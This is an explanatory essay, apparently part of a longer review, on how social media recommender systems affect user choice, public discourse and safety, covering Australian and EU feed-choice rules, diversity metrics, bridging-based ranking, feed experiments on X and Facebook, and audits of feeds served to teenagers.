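In October 2025 an Amsterdam court heard a case that the digital rights group Bits of Freedom had brought against Meta. Facebook and Instagram offered a feed without profiling, but the apps returned users to the profiled one. Having to select the alternative again on every visit left users with little real choice. The court ordered Meta to make the alternative easy for Dutch users to choose and to keep their choice in place when they reopened the app. Meta said it would appeal.

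### Australia's choice of default feed

In September, the Prime Minister of Australia announced in *My feed, My Way* (2026) that platforms would have to notify new and existing users and ask them to choose a default feed. Users could opt in to personalised recommendations or opt out of them.

GeekRadar's *Australia's online safety vote puts the default social feed in users' hands* (2026) points out that the alternative feed would show posts from the accounts a person follows, but that the plan doesn't specify how platforms must order them. A platform could still rank them by predicted clicks, so it is not quite right to describe the plan as switching off the algorithm, as press reports often did.

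The choice does not appear in the official draft either. The Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), released for consultation on 8 September, allowed the communications minister to require particular services to provide "user empowerment tools", such as control over the kind of content they recommend. It defined a recommender as a feature that selects material using any information associated with a person's account. Read literally, this includes a feed of followed accounts, because the list of those accounts is associated with the person's account. Rules about the choice of feed will therefore need a narrower definition.

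Parliament amended the bill and passed it on 25 November 2026, by 97 votes to 43 in the House of Representatives and 36 to 23 in the Senate, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). The Act's wording may therefore differ from the September draft. According to GeekRadar, the vote gave the minister the power to require a choice of feed but did not itself create one. The government has consulted on the rules and announced a 12-month transition for the wider duty of care. Breaching that duty carries a maximum penalty of A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

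It is uncertain how many people would leave the personalised feed. eNCA's *Amusing or addictive* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 6,000 people in six countries, in which only one in five said they would switch off personalised recommendations. Most of the experts in Pearlman's *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (2026) would have preferred the personalised feed to be off until someone asks for it. The evidence on defaults suggests that this would greatly change how many people use each feed. It would also apply to everyone who ignores the notification, including some who would prefer recommendations. Asking people directly and saving their answer respects their choice better than either default, provided the two buttons are equally easy to press.

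In *Australia Wants an Off Switch for 'The Algorithm.' That's the Wrong Fix*, Angus, Burgess and Third (2026) welcome the duty of care but object to blaming algorithms. Their objection has some force, because an off switch lets people avoid a poor recommender without requiring anyone to build them a better one.

### Is risk-based law too narrow?

Stray and colleagues consider risk-based regulation narrower than value-sensitive design because it covers only potential harms and because companies generally reduce those harms after building the system.

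The first criticism applies well to the duty of care. The September draft listed the material and conduct from which services must protect people. According to an analysis by UTS (2026), a university in Sydney, this list defines the whole scope of the duty for adults, which is likely to keep platforms focused on taking content down. An operator could meet such a duty with a feed that didn't help users learn anything or make new friends. But the criticism does not apply to all of the law. A European can refuse profiling, object to the use of their data or ask for reasons for a demotion without showing that the feed harmed them. These provisions protect autonomy and fairness directly, though they do not specify what a company's ranking should achieve.

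The second criticism describes the legal texts less accurately. The DSA requires a platform to assess the risks before it introduces anything likely to have a critical impact on them. The Australian draft went further by requiring an assessment before any change that could introduce new or additional risks. It also required providers to identify the design features responsible and to record how well they expected their remedies to work and why. A team that took this seriously would carry out much of an empirical investigation.

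In practice, though, a company can comply by assessing a finished feature shortly before launch. By then it has chosen the objective, trained the model and promised the results to managers. Value-sensitive design would start with whether to optimise for clicks at all, and would involve the people affected. The preamble to the DSA encourages platforms to involve users and affected groups in risk assessments "where appropriate", but does not require it, and the company still writes the assessment.

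The main reply to Stray and colleagues is that only a legal duty binds a company that does not want to change. A court had to order Meta, for example, to make its users' choice of feed permanent. Legal duties also help employees who already support a limit, because they can tell colleagues that it is not negotiable even if it reduces clicks. In Australia, a company with A$4 billion in turnover could owe up to A$200 million for a breach, which may well be more than it would earn by ignoring the duty. The legislation also aims to give users more ways to seek compensation, according to *Digital duty of care laws* (Taylor, 2026).

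The Australian opposition and the US ambassador warned that vague definitions of harm and large penalties would push platforms to censor lawful speech. In *Coalition opposes Labor's digital duty of care bill it's current form*, the Liberal Party also objected to the power the draft gave the minister. Even people who support the law's aims can reasonably share these concerns, because a platform faces a large fine for leaving up too much and usually a much smaller one for taking down too much. The concerns are also a reason to prefer rules about choice, notice and explanation where such rules are enough, since these do not require the government to decide which lawful posts are harmful.

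A law can require platforms to offer a feed without profiling much more easily than it can require that feed to be good. A platform could comply with Article 38 by offering a list of popular videos that almost nobody wants, then cite the low use of that list as evidence that people prefer profiling. To offer a real choice, its designers would have to ask people who refuse profiling what they want to see, and test whether the alternative feed provides it.

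## Public discourse: diversity, accuracy and hostility between groups

A feed can respect all its readers' rights and still leave them badly informed about their country, or more hostile to people who vote differently. Individual readers are unlikely to notice, because these are conditions of a whole society. Designers who want to improve these conditions need some idea of what good public debate looks like, but theorists of democracy disagree about that.

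### What diversity is for

According to Helberger (2019), in *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, how diverse a recommender should be depends on what one expects of the media in a democracy. Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2022), in *RADio*, take four models of democracy from Helberger's work. Suppose a city plans to close a hospital. The models might lead to these feeds:

| Model | What news should do | What the recommender might show | Balance of viewpoints |
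|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Serve people's own choices and development | Football to football fans; the closure to readers who follow local politics | No requirement |
| Participatory | Help people act as citizens | The closure to everyone, in language that suits each reader | In line with the available articles |
| Deliberative | Foster rational debate | The closure to everyone, with calm arguments from each side | Equal |
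| Critical | Challenge injustice and inspire action | Angry reports by patients and cleaners whom other coverage ignores | More than their usual share for neglected views |

An operator who asks for more diversity could therefore mean a calmer feed or an angrier one.

The liberal model is closest to what most recommenders already do. Helberger explains that on this view people may read about cats and celebrities as long as they know enough to vote. A recommender may give popular opinions more prominence, since nobody has a right to an audience, but it must not deliberately exclude an opinion or manipulate readers. It must also understand what readers want, which it can only partly infer from clicks.

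Engineers usually measure diversity as the average dissimilarity between the items in a list. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) calls this descriptive diversity, as opposed to normative diversity, which serves a social goal. A descriptive measure gives the last three feeds in the table the same score if their articles are equally dissimilar.

### The RADio metrics

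*Recommenders with a mission* (2020) proposed five measures of normative diversity. They had different scales, and most ignored the order of the articles. RADio restates all five as a distance between two distributions, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common):

| Measure | What it compares | What the models ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Topics, or reading difficulty, in the list and in the reader's history | Liberal: a close match on both; participatory: a close match on difficulty only |
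| Fragmentation | The news stories in two readers' lists | Liberal: a large distance; participatory and deliberative: a small one |
| Activation | How emotional the list and the available articles are | Deliberative: low; participatory: medium; critical: high |
| Representation | Political viewpoints in the list and in the available articles | As in the first table |
| Alternative voices | The share of minority voices in the list and in the available articles | Participatory: medium; critical: high |

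The distance comes from the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If *P* is the distribution in the available articles and *Q* the distribution in the list, then

JS(*P*, *Q*) = H(average of *P* and *Q*) − ½H(*P*) − ½H(*Q*)

where H is the entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads over its categories. Suppose the available articles split 50/50 between two viewpoints and the list splits 80/20. The average is 65/35, with an entropy of 0.934 bits. The other two entropies are 1 and 0.722, so the divergence is 0.934 − 0.861, or about 0.07 bits. RADio reports the square root, about 0.27, because the square root has the mathematical properties of a distance.

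Readers give the most attention to the top of a list, so RADio can weight each article by 1 ÷ its position. Suppose two of the ten articles in a list are from the less common viewpoint. If those two come last, they carry only 7% of the weight, and the distance rises from 0.27 to 0.42, so the list looks badly skewed. If they come first, they carry 51%, and the distance falls to 0.01, so the list looks almost perfectly balanced.

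The scores don't indicate the direction of a difference. If 20% of the available articles feature minority voices, a list where 50% do scores 0.27, and a list where 2% do scores 0.26. A newsroom that follows the critical model would welcome the first list and be alarmed by the second. *D-RDW* (2025), which tests a news recommender with these metrics, aims for large distances because party mentions in its data are unevenly split. But a list that is even more uneven could also produce a large distance, so designers need to check the shares directly or set a target for them.

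Vrijenhoek and colleagues tested the metrics on records from MSN News. On representation, four neural recommenders scored 0.12 to 0.14, and a random selection scored 0.26. Random picks should resemble the available articles on average, but a single short list can differ from them greatly, especially when the first of ten articles carries a third of the weight. Designers should therefore compare a score with a random list's score as well as with zero.

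The labels behind the scores are also crude. The software counted a person named in an article as a minority voice if it could not link them to a Wikipedia page, so a minister's little-known adviser would count as one. The metric also treats two left-wing parties as being as different from each other as the far left and the far right. Vrijenhoek and colleagues had no correct labels to check the software against. They offer RADio as a tool for monitoring a newsroom against its own goals, and they set no threshold for "diverse enough".

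### Do recommenders trap people in filter bubbles?

In their synthesis, Stray and colleagues find little support for the idea that recommenders surround people with views they already hold, a fear that motivates much of the interest in diversity. Personalised news services show different readers quite similar news, and social media users read a wider range of sources than other people, though they also read more partisan ones.

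X's algorithm showed some people more posts from the opposing political side. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared the posts that participants would see in the algorithmic and chronological feeds. Conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political content in Democrats' algorithmic feeds and 5.4% in their chronological feeds. Both figures are low, and the chronological figure mostly reflects whom people had chosen to follow.

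There is also little evidence that a lack of diversity is driving polarisation. In the United States, polarisation began to rise decades before social media existed, and several countries with similar internet use have not become more polarised. When researchers paid people to leave social media for several weeks, disagreement over issues fell slightly among Americans, but a measure of ethnic polarisation rose in Bosnia and Herzegovina, perhaps because people there had less contact with other groups.

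Stray and colleagues see better evidence for a different mechanism, in which ranking by engagement favours divisive posts. In the 2023 audit of Twitter, for example, the engagement-based feed contained more hostility towards the other party. If this is the main problem, adding opposing views will not solve it, and could make it worse if the added posts are insulting.

### Accuracy and bridging-based ranking

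Fabricated stories have spread faster on Twitter than genuine ones, but Stray and colleagues say it is unclear how much of this is due to the recommender and how much to people's own decisions to share. A platform can employ fact-checkers, but they can review only a few posts, and many users suspect them of bias.

Bridging-based ranking takes another approach. It favours items that win approval from people who usually disagree, even if other items have more supporters overall. The best-known example is Community Notes on X, where users write short corrections to misleading posts. Stefan Wojcik and colleagues described the method in 2022, when the feature was called Birdwatch:

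1. A contributor writes a note explaining what is wrong or missing in a post.
2. Other contributors rate the note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0).
3. A model looks for the values that best explain all the ratings, using the formula: rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).
4. X displays the note if its estimated helpfulness is high enough, with a threshold of 0.40 in the original version.

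The model infers viewpoints from who tends to agree with whom, so nobody has to declare a party. The last term accounts for any support that comes from a shared viewpoint.

Suppose 80 raters lean left (viewpoint −1) and 20 lean right (+1), all equally generous, and the overall average is 0.25. Note A gets a "helpful" from 95% of the left and 5% of the right, or 77% of all raters. Note B gets one from 70% of each side. Under majority rule, A wins. In the model, A's ratings are 0.50 plus or minus 0.45 depending on the rater's side, so its helpfulness is 0.50 − 0.25, or 0.25. B's is 0.70 − 0.25, or 0.45, and only B appears. (The real system also shrinks its estimates towards zero, which makes the threshold harder to reach.)

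X does not decide at any of these steps whether a note is true. The method relies on the idea that a correction is more likely to be right if it convinces even people who would have preferred the original post to be true. This seems reasonable for a photograph with the wrong date. It works less well when the parties disagree about the facts, because an accurate note about election fraud may never convince one side. The absence of a note is therefore weak evidence that a post is accurate. A false note could also pass if both sides share the false belief.

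A recommender can apply the same idea by ranking posts according to who has liked them or who it predicts would like them. Facebook has used approval from diverse groups as a signal for ranking comments.

### Experiments that switched the algorithm off or on

The first large experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, when academics worked with Meta to change the feeds of consenting users for three months. In one, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one. People spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. In another, Guess's team removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. Participants saw less content from untrustworthy sources but also knew less about the news. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut the content that Facebook users saw from like-minded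 sources by about a third.

None of these changes had a detectable effect on affective polarisation. This is good evidence that three months of a chronological feed or of fewer like-minded posts does not make established users less hostile, but weaker evidence that the algorithm had never affected them. Meta also temporarily changed its normal ranking around the election to limit misinformation, so the comparison group's feed was not entirely ordinary.

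Gauthier and colleagues tested whether an algorithm's effects persist after someone switches it off. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, without the company's involvement. About a quarter had already been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could study the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

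Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on political attitudes, but switching it on moved people's views on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican priorities, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. One likely reason switching it off had no such effect is that people kept following the conservative activists whom the algorithm had shown them. But people who start with a chronological feed have chosen it, and they may react differently from other users for reasons the researchers could not measure.

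The algorithm also changed where political information came from. Posts from news organisations were 58% less common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, while posts from political activists were 27% more common.

Neither switch changed affective polarisation, so an operator that monitored only hostility between parties would have concluded that the algorithm was politically harmless, even though it was changing people's opinions.

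### Experiments that re-ranked posts by their content

Switching between whole feeds changes many things at once. In the summer of 2024, Piccardi and colleagues instead used a browser extension to change the position of one kind of post on X. A language model checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence or undemocratic practices, and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post counted as hostile if it had at least four of these features. About a third of the political posts were hostile by this measure, and they made up 10.6% of all the posts participants saw.

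The experiment lasted ten days, and the feeds changed only in the last seven. The researchers ran two separate comparisons:

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, out of 100 | +2.1 (95% interval 0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Anger while using the feed, out of 100 | −5.1 | +5.1 |

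The results in the two directions support each other, which makes chance a less likely explanation, although both intervals for warmth come close to zero. The changes in anger did not appear in the survey after the experiment. Time spent, likes and reposts did not change significantly. All participants identified with a party, and at least 5% of each participant's feed was political, so the effect on a typical user might be smaller.

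Stray and colleagues took this approach further in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, their six-month experiment on Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 US election. They tested five algorithms:

- *Uprank Bridging* moved up posts and comments that contained reasoning, personal stories, compassion, respect, curiosity or a sense of shared interests.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same, but also moved down insults, threats, stereotyping, fearmongering and moral outrage.
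- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced political posts with surprising ones, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both sides to value. The model scored each post from 1 to 5 for an average Republican and an average Democrat, and the lower score counted. A post with scores of 5 and 2 would therefore lose to one with two 3s.
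- *Add News* inserted posts from credible news outlets.

The table gives the effects on polarisation and on an index of user experience, in SD, and on minutes of use per day on X. The index asks, among other things, whether people had learned something useful or seen content they thought bad for the world. An asterisk marks results that are significant at the 5% level:

| Algorithm | Polarisation | User experience | Time on X |
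|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | +0.19 |
| All five together | −0.027* | −0.038* | +0.32* |

Across all five, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other fell by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Active time fell slightly on Facebook and Reddit. Well-being, empathy for the other party and support for political violence did not change significantly.

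News knowledge did not improve either, even for people whose feeds contained extra news. The test had only five headlines to mark as true or false, so it could easily have missed a small gain. Among participants who were not Democrats, scores fell by 0.15 SD. This was one of 24 subgroup comparisons and may be due to chance, but a platform that adopted these algorithms should check for this drop.

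### How far to trust a small effect

The main result pools five different algorithms, as the researchers had planned. All five estimates point towards less polarisation, so the average is fairly credible. The experiment gives much weaker evidence about which algorithm to use. If none of the five had any effect, there would be roughly a 23% chance that at least one looked significant at the 5% level. The estimates for the two bridging algorithms are also too uncertain to establish that moving toxic posts down caused the reduction.

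Even the pooled effect of 0.027 SD is close to the limit of what the experiment could detect, though it is significant at the 5% level. The 1.5-degree fall alone is significant only at the 10% level, with a 95% interval from a fall of about 3 degrees to a rise of 0.1. Part of the change came from people feeling less warmly towards their own party, which not everyone would consider an improvement.

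The figures for time spent need more caution. The pooled estimates for all five algorithms almost exactly match those for the two bridging algorithms on every platform, and the paper does not explain why. For X, a simple average of the five separate estimates is a rise of 0.13 minutes, not the pooled figure of 0.32. If the pooled row covers only the bridging algorithms, the evidence that healthier feeds keep people on X for longer is weaker than the headline result suggests.

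Dropout probably did little to bias the comparison between groups. Most of the people missing from the analysis removed the extension within a week, but no feed changed until at least 14 days after a person signed up, so the new rankings could not have caused these early departures. Later dropout was similar in every group. The bigger problem is that the participants may not represent other users, since the researchers had to screen about 255,000 people to find them.

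The sample also leaned left, with 62% Democrats. This probably matters little for the main result, because polarisation fell by similar amounts among Democrats (0.026 SD) and everyone else (0.032 SD). The platform may matter more, because polarisation fell by 0.015 SD among people who had not used X in the two weeks before the experiment, which was not statistically significant.

The restriction to desktop browsers probably made the effect smaller. Participants spent an average of about 8.5 minutes a day on the three sites in the browser, while those in Piccardi's experiment spent 44 minutes on X alone. This difference may partly explain why one week of treatment in that experiment had at least as large an effect as several months in this one.

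A change of 1.5 degrees is small compared with the average gap between the parties, which was about 40 degrees and would still be about 39. Stray and colleagues point out that it would reverse two and a half years of growth in polarisation in the United States, which has been about 0.6 degrees a year. One-off interventions, such as correcting people's false beliefs about the other party, produce a larger average change of 5.4 degrees. However, those effects may fade, and someone has to reach each person individually, whereas a platform could apply a new ranking to everyone indefinitely.

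The value of the change also depends on whether warmer feelings affect behaviour or other political attitudes. Some researchers have found only limited evidence that affective polarisation weakens support for democratic norms or encourages violence, and the experiment found no change in support for violence. A small, lasting reduction in hostility with little loss of use still seems worth having, but a company should not expect it to protect elections.

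### Who decides what counts as hostile

In each of these experiments, a few researchers decided which political speech should move up or down. Piccardi and colleagues took their eight features from earlier research on threats to democracy that apply to both parties. One of them, opposition to cooperation between the parties, can be a respectable position. A post that only rejects a compromise would not be moved, because four features are required, but an angry post claiming that an election was stolen might have four whether or not the claim is true.

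The definition of "constructive" is just as open to dispute. An algorithm that ranks moral outrage lower suits the deliberative model of democracy, but on the critical model it could silence the people with most reason to be angry. Sax (2022), in *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory*, objects that work on news recommenders relies too heavily on liberal and deliberative theories, in which conflict is to be resolved rationally, and neglects agonism, the tradition in which conflict is a lasting part of democracy. Stray and colleagues cite this tradition and say they want to make conflict constructive, not eliminate it. Even so, Challenging Stereotypes excluded posts that its classifier rated as clearly liberal or clearly conservative, and limited pessimistic ones.

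Classifiers also have unintended effects. The team dropped a classifier for nuance because its scores mostly reflected comment length, and one for profanity because it penalised too many constructive posts. The team did not systematically validate the language model's predictions of what Republicans and Democrats would value. Before launch, an operator could swap the party names in a sample of posts and check whether the scores change. The operator could also have people from each party label the same posts, to check whether the classifier wrongly demotes one side's posts more often.

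Basing the decision on users' approval, as Community Notes does, takes some power away from the company. But the company still chooses the threshold, and the model reduces disagreement to one main divide. A small religious minority with members on both sides of that divide has little influence on the result, so a post that offends them could still count as bridging.

Keeping an existing algorithm and leaving political speech alone is not neutral, since X's ordinary ranking changed people's political opinions in Gauthier's experiment. The stronger objection to intervening is that platforms could do it secretly. In Piccardi's experiment, 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience, though they had agreed to take part in a study. A company that changed everyone's feed in this way could influence how millions of people feel about a party without their knowledge.

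The company could reduce this problem by publishing its definitions, asking a panel from across the political spectrum to approve them, and letting users turn the ranking off. Making the ranking opt-in would respect users' choices more fully, but few people change such settings, and those who most dislike the other party may be the least likely to do so.

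## Safety: protecting users from harmful content and harmful sequences of content

A video that explains a method of suicide is dangerous in any feed. A diet video is harmless to most people but may set back someone who is recovering from an eating disorder. A hundred videos about loneliness in one evening may harm a teenager even if nobody would object to any one of them. To prevent these harms, the system needs different information and a different response:

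| Problem | What the system has to know | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| An item that is harmful in itself | What the item contains | Exclude it from recommendations |
| An item that is harmful to some people | What it contains and who is likely to see it | Demote it |
| A sequence that is harmful through repetition | What the person has already seen | Limit repetition |

According to Stray and colleagues, social media companies have mostly treated safety as a matter for content moderation. Moderators judge posts one at a time, so they can catch a harmful post but not a harmful sequence of posts.

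### Exclusion, demotion and limits on repetition

An operator can exclude a post from recommendations but leave it on the author's page. The more harm a post could do, the lower the probability of harm that justifies excluding it. If showing someone a suicide method does 50 times as much harm as showing them a harmless video does good, the system should exclude any video with more than a 1 in 51 chance (about 2%) of containing a method. If the harm were only twice the good, the threshold would be 33%. A 2% threshold will also exclude many videos in which people describe their recovery, so the operator may want staff to review the doubtful cases.

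People can still find harmful material elsewhere when a recommender excludes it. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) models a recommender that never suggests harmful content and a user who can ignore its suggestions and pick something from the rest of the internet. What people watch also affects what they want next, so a series of permitted videos that resemble the excluded ones could make this user more likely to seek out the excluded ones.

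Demotion suits items that many people can safely see. The system subtracts a penalty in proportion to the estimated risk:

score after demotion = score − *w* × P(the item is harmful)

Suppose a workout video scores 0.50 and a classifier gives it a 40% chance of promoting extreme dieting. Subtracting *w* times that probability lowers the score to 0.38 for adults, with a *w* of 0.3, and to 0.10 for teenagers, with a *w* of 1, so most teenagers will never see it. Age is a crude guide to who is vulnerable, but a more precise one would require the system to infer people's health.

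In addition to a post's content, classifiers increasingly use its context, including who wrote it, who is likely to see it and how others have reacted. Stray and colleagues warn that topic classifiers often work poorly on less popular subjects. This is a particular safety problem if a small community uses its own slang for self-harm. They also note that people can see a lot of questionable material because they joined a group where it is common, so an operator may do better to stop recommending the group than to demote its posts one by one.

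Harmful sequences can arise when a recommender counts attention as interest. In *Der Algorithmus zieht dich digital aus* (Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, 2026), Anneke Buffone, who was a researcher at Meta for almost seven years, compares this to driving past a car accident. Most drivers look, but they don't want to see more accidents. A recommender that counts the look as interest will show another accident, and the person may look again.

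The obvious remedy is to cap how often a topic can appear. In 2023, YouTube began limiting repeated recommendations of some videos to American teenagers, including videos that idealise particular body weights. Even with a limit of two diet videos in every 20, a teenager who watches 300 short videos a day could see 30 about dieting. If the system treats dieting, fasting, calorie counting, weight-loss diaries and body comparison as five separate topics, each can stay within its limit while together they fill half the feed. A useful cap therefore counts related topics together and carries the count from one session to the next.

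An operator can also make a harmful sequence easier to leave. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a method for video recommenders that treats each suggestion as a link between two videos. It replaces a few links to give viewers of radical content a shorter way out, while keeping the suggestions relevant. Suppose every radical video has ten suggestions, nine of which lead to other radical videos. Someone who clicks at random will need ten clicks on average to reach a video that isn't radical. Replacing one of the nine on each radical video with a suggestion that isn't radical reduces the average to five.

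### Why averages hide the worst cases

Suppose 100 people each see 100 posts. If two people see only harmful posts and the rest see none, 2% of all views are harmful, the same share as if everyone saw two harmful posts. Platforms often report safety as the share of all views that are harmful, which doesn't distinguish between these cases. An engineer may also lower that share by reducing exposure among people who see few harmful posts, without helping those who see many.

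In 2020 Ashudeep Singh and colleagues proposed a method that concentrates on the people with the worst feeds. It applies reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, in five steps:

1. The system makes a series of recommendations to many users and records each person's sequence.
2. It calculates what share of each sequence was harmful.
3. It ranks the sequences by that share and takes the worst fraction, *α*.
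4. It averages the harmful share within that fraction. Statisticians call this average the conditional value at risk, or CVaR.
5. It adjusts its recommendations to increase user satisfaction and reduce the CVaR, then repeats the process.

In simplified form, it tries to maximise

average satisfaction − *λ* × CVaR

where *λ* (lambda) sets the importance of safety. In the example of the 100 people, the CVaR depends on *α* as follows:

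| Fraction counted as worst affected (*α*) | Two people see only harmful posts | Everyone sees 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 2% |
| 5% | 40% | 2% |
| 10% | 20% | 2% |
| 100% (the ordinary average) | 2% | 2% |

Suppose the concentrated feed has an average satisfaction of 0.70, the even one has 0.68, and *λ* is 0.1. A system that penalises the ordinary average scores them 0.698 and 0.678, so it picks the concentrated feed. If it uses the worst 5% instead, the scores are 0.660 and 0.678, so it picks the even one.

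Singh's team tested the method in a simulated film service, treating violence as the unhealthy content. Stray and colleagues report that it reduced the share of unhealthy recommendations, both for the worst-affected users and on average, with little loss of user satisfaction. Real users may behave differently from simulated ones, and classifiers in a real service would miss some of the harm.

The method works without identifying vulnerable users in advance, which avoids some intrusive guesses about people's health. *Improving Minimax Group Fairness in Sequential Recommendation* (2025) uses the same measure to improve recommendations for poorly served users. Training focuses on the examples the model currently predicts worst, without any labels for age or sex.

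Depending on the choice of *α*, the CVaR can still be low when a few users see mostly harmful posts. If one user in 1,000 sees only harmful posts and nobody else sees any, the average harmful share among the worst-affected 5% is just 2%. The method also uses the share of a user's posts that are harmful, not the number. Someone who sees two harmful posts out of three has a share of 67%, while someone who sees 60 out of 600 has a share of 10% but may be in more danger. The CVaR is only a penalty, so an operator that wants a firm limit has to add a constraint.

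### Do recommendations radicalise people?

The harmful sequence people fear most leads from ordinary videos to extremist ones. Stray and colleagues distinguish radicalisation, in which a few people break with mainstream norms and may turn to violence, from the broad hardening of political divisions. Recommendations played a part in several documented cases of far-right and terrorist radicalisation, but so did chat rooms, friends, people's own searches and events in their lives. We cannot tell from case histories what would have happened without the recommender.

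Some researchers have mapped which YouTube channels the site recommends alongside which others. In 2020 Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues simulated viewers clicking through such a map at random and found that they could get from milder channels to more extreme ones. The map cannot show how many people do this, because the researchers collected the recommendations without personalisation and real viewers do not click at random.

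The *Wall Street Journal* set up about 100 automated accounts, or bots, on TikTok and had each watch only videos on particular topics. Audits of this kind generally find that a bot is recommended more of whatever it watches. In 2023 Muhammad Haroon and colleagues reported on 100,000 bots they had trained on YouTube to mimic users with different political leanings. Channels the team classed as problematic never supplied more than 2.5% of the recommendations, but 36% of the bots encountered at least one. This broad category included some commentators whom many people would not call extremists.

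Bots can help separate a recommender's influence from the user's, although they cannot show whether recommendations change anyone's mind, because a bot's tastes are fixed. In 2024 Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues had bots replay the viewing histories of real YouTube users. Some bots then kept copying the user's choices, while others followed the recommendations. The second group ended up with less partisan viewing, especially when the user they had copied was a heavy consumer of partisan videos. Users' own choices apparently led them to partisan content more than the recommender did.

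Panels record what real people watch. In an earlier study of the browsing of some 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019, Hosseinmardi's team found that far-right viewing on YouTube followed the same patterns as on the rest of the web, including sites with no recommender. In a smaller panel of 1,181 Americans in 2020, Annie Chen and colleagues found that 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. These viewers tended to have high levels of racial and gender resentment already, and often subscribed to the channels or arrived through links from other sites. YouTube rarely recommended the channels to people who did not subscribe to them. It had reduced its recommendations of borderline videos in 2019, so the 2020 findings may not apply to earlier years.

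Panels are too small to show whether recommendations occasionally push someone towards violence. Suppose one user in 100,000 would become violent each year without the recommender, and the recommender doubles that rate. A panel of 300,000 would contain about six such people a year instead of three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Experiments inside a platform can isolate the recommender's effect on what people view. People whom Twitter randomly assigned to a chronological feed saw more politically extreme material than people with the ranked feed. Taken together, this evidence makes it unlikely that recommenders routinely lead ordinary viewers to extremism. Recommenders could still supply a small, already interested group with plenty of extreme material, and an operator would need to look at the worst-affected users to find that group.

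### What teenagers' accounts receive

Several organisations have tested what platforms recommend to children by registering accounts with a teenager's age. In 2025 Fatmaelzahraa Eltaher and colleagues compared accounts for 13-year-olds and 18-year-olds on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. On YouTube, they judged 15% of the videos recommended to the younger accounts during passive scrolling to be harmful, compared with about 8% for the older ones. One would expect working protections to result in a lower share for the younger accounts.

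Other audits examine what happens after a teenager shows an interest. For an October 2025 report, Amnesty International's researchers ran three TikTok accounts in France as 13-year-olds and watched the sad videos that appeared. Within 20 minutes, videos about mental health filled nearly all of each feed, and up to half of them were sad or depressive. Two of the accounts received videos expressing suicidal thoughts within 45 minutes. The Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide prevention charity, used accounts set up as a 15-year-old girl's that had already engaged with posts about suicide, self-harm and depression. It classed 97% of the videos Instagram then recommended and 96% of those TikTok recommended as harmful.

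These last figures are alarming, but they come from a worst-case test, not a typical teenager's feed. The charity chose the history for that purpose, and campaigners decided what counted as harmful. A real teenager might also have skipped some videos or looked for something else. Still, the audits are good evidence that the systems did not reliably limit repetition for the children who most needed it.

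Internal Meta research that Reuters described in October 2025 shows how harmful content can concentrate among some users. Researchers surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year and examined what Instagram had shown them. For the 223 who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, 10.5% of what they saw was related to eating disorders, such as judgements of people's bodies, compared with 3.3% for the others. The average across all the teenagers would be about 4.7%, less than half the figure for the vulnerable group. The study could not establish whether the posts made these teenagers feel worse or whether teenagers who felt bad paid more attention to such posts, but either possibility is a reason to limit how often Instagram shows them such posts.

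In October 2025, Meta said it would limit teenagers on Instagram to content comparable to a PG-13 film, so these figures may no longer describe its feeds. Outsiders should still test such promises. In a September 2025 report, the former Meta engineer Arturo Béjar and academic researchers judged 30 of 47 Instagram safety tools for teenagers ineffective or no longer available. Meta disputed the findings. Buffone also objects that parental controls shift responsibility to families, since few parents have 45 minutes a day to check several apps.

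### What the law requires of feeds for minors

Lawmakers and courts have begun to regulate what platforms recommend to children, but they differ in how far they reach into the ranking:

| Source | What it asks of the recommender | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, July 2025 | Give more weight to what minors say they want than to their behaviour; prevent repeated exposure to content such as dieting videos; let minors reset their feed | Behaviour remains a permitted signal, with no numerical limit on repetition |
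| UK Online Safety Act and its codes, in force for children since July 2025 | Keep pornography and the promotion of suicide, self-harm and eating disorders out of children's feeds; demote content such as violence and bullying; let children say what they do not want | Adults' feeds, and how the system ranks everything else |
| New Mexico court order against Meta, August 2026 | Never recommend a minor's account to an adult who is not already connected to it | The ranking of posts and videos, autoplay and endless scrolling |

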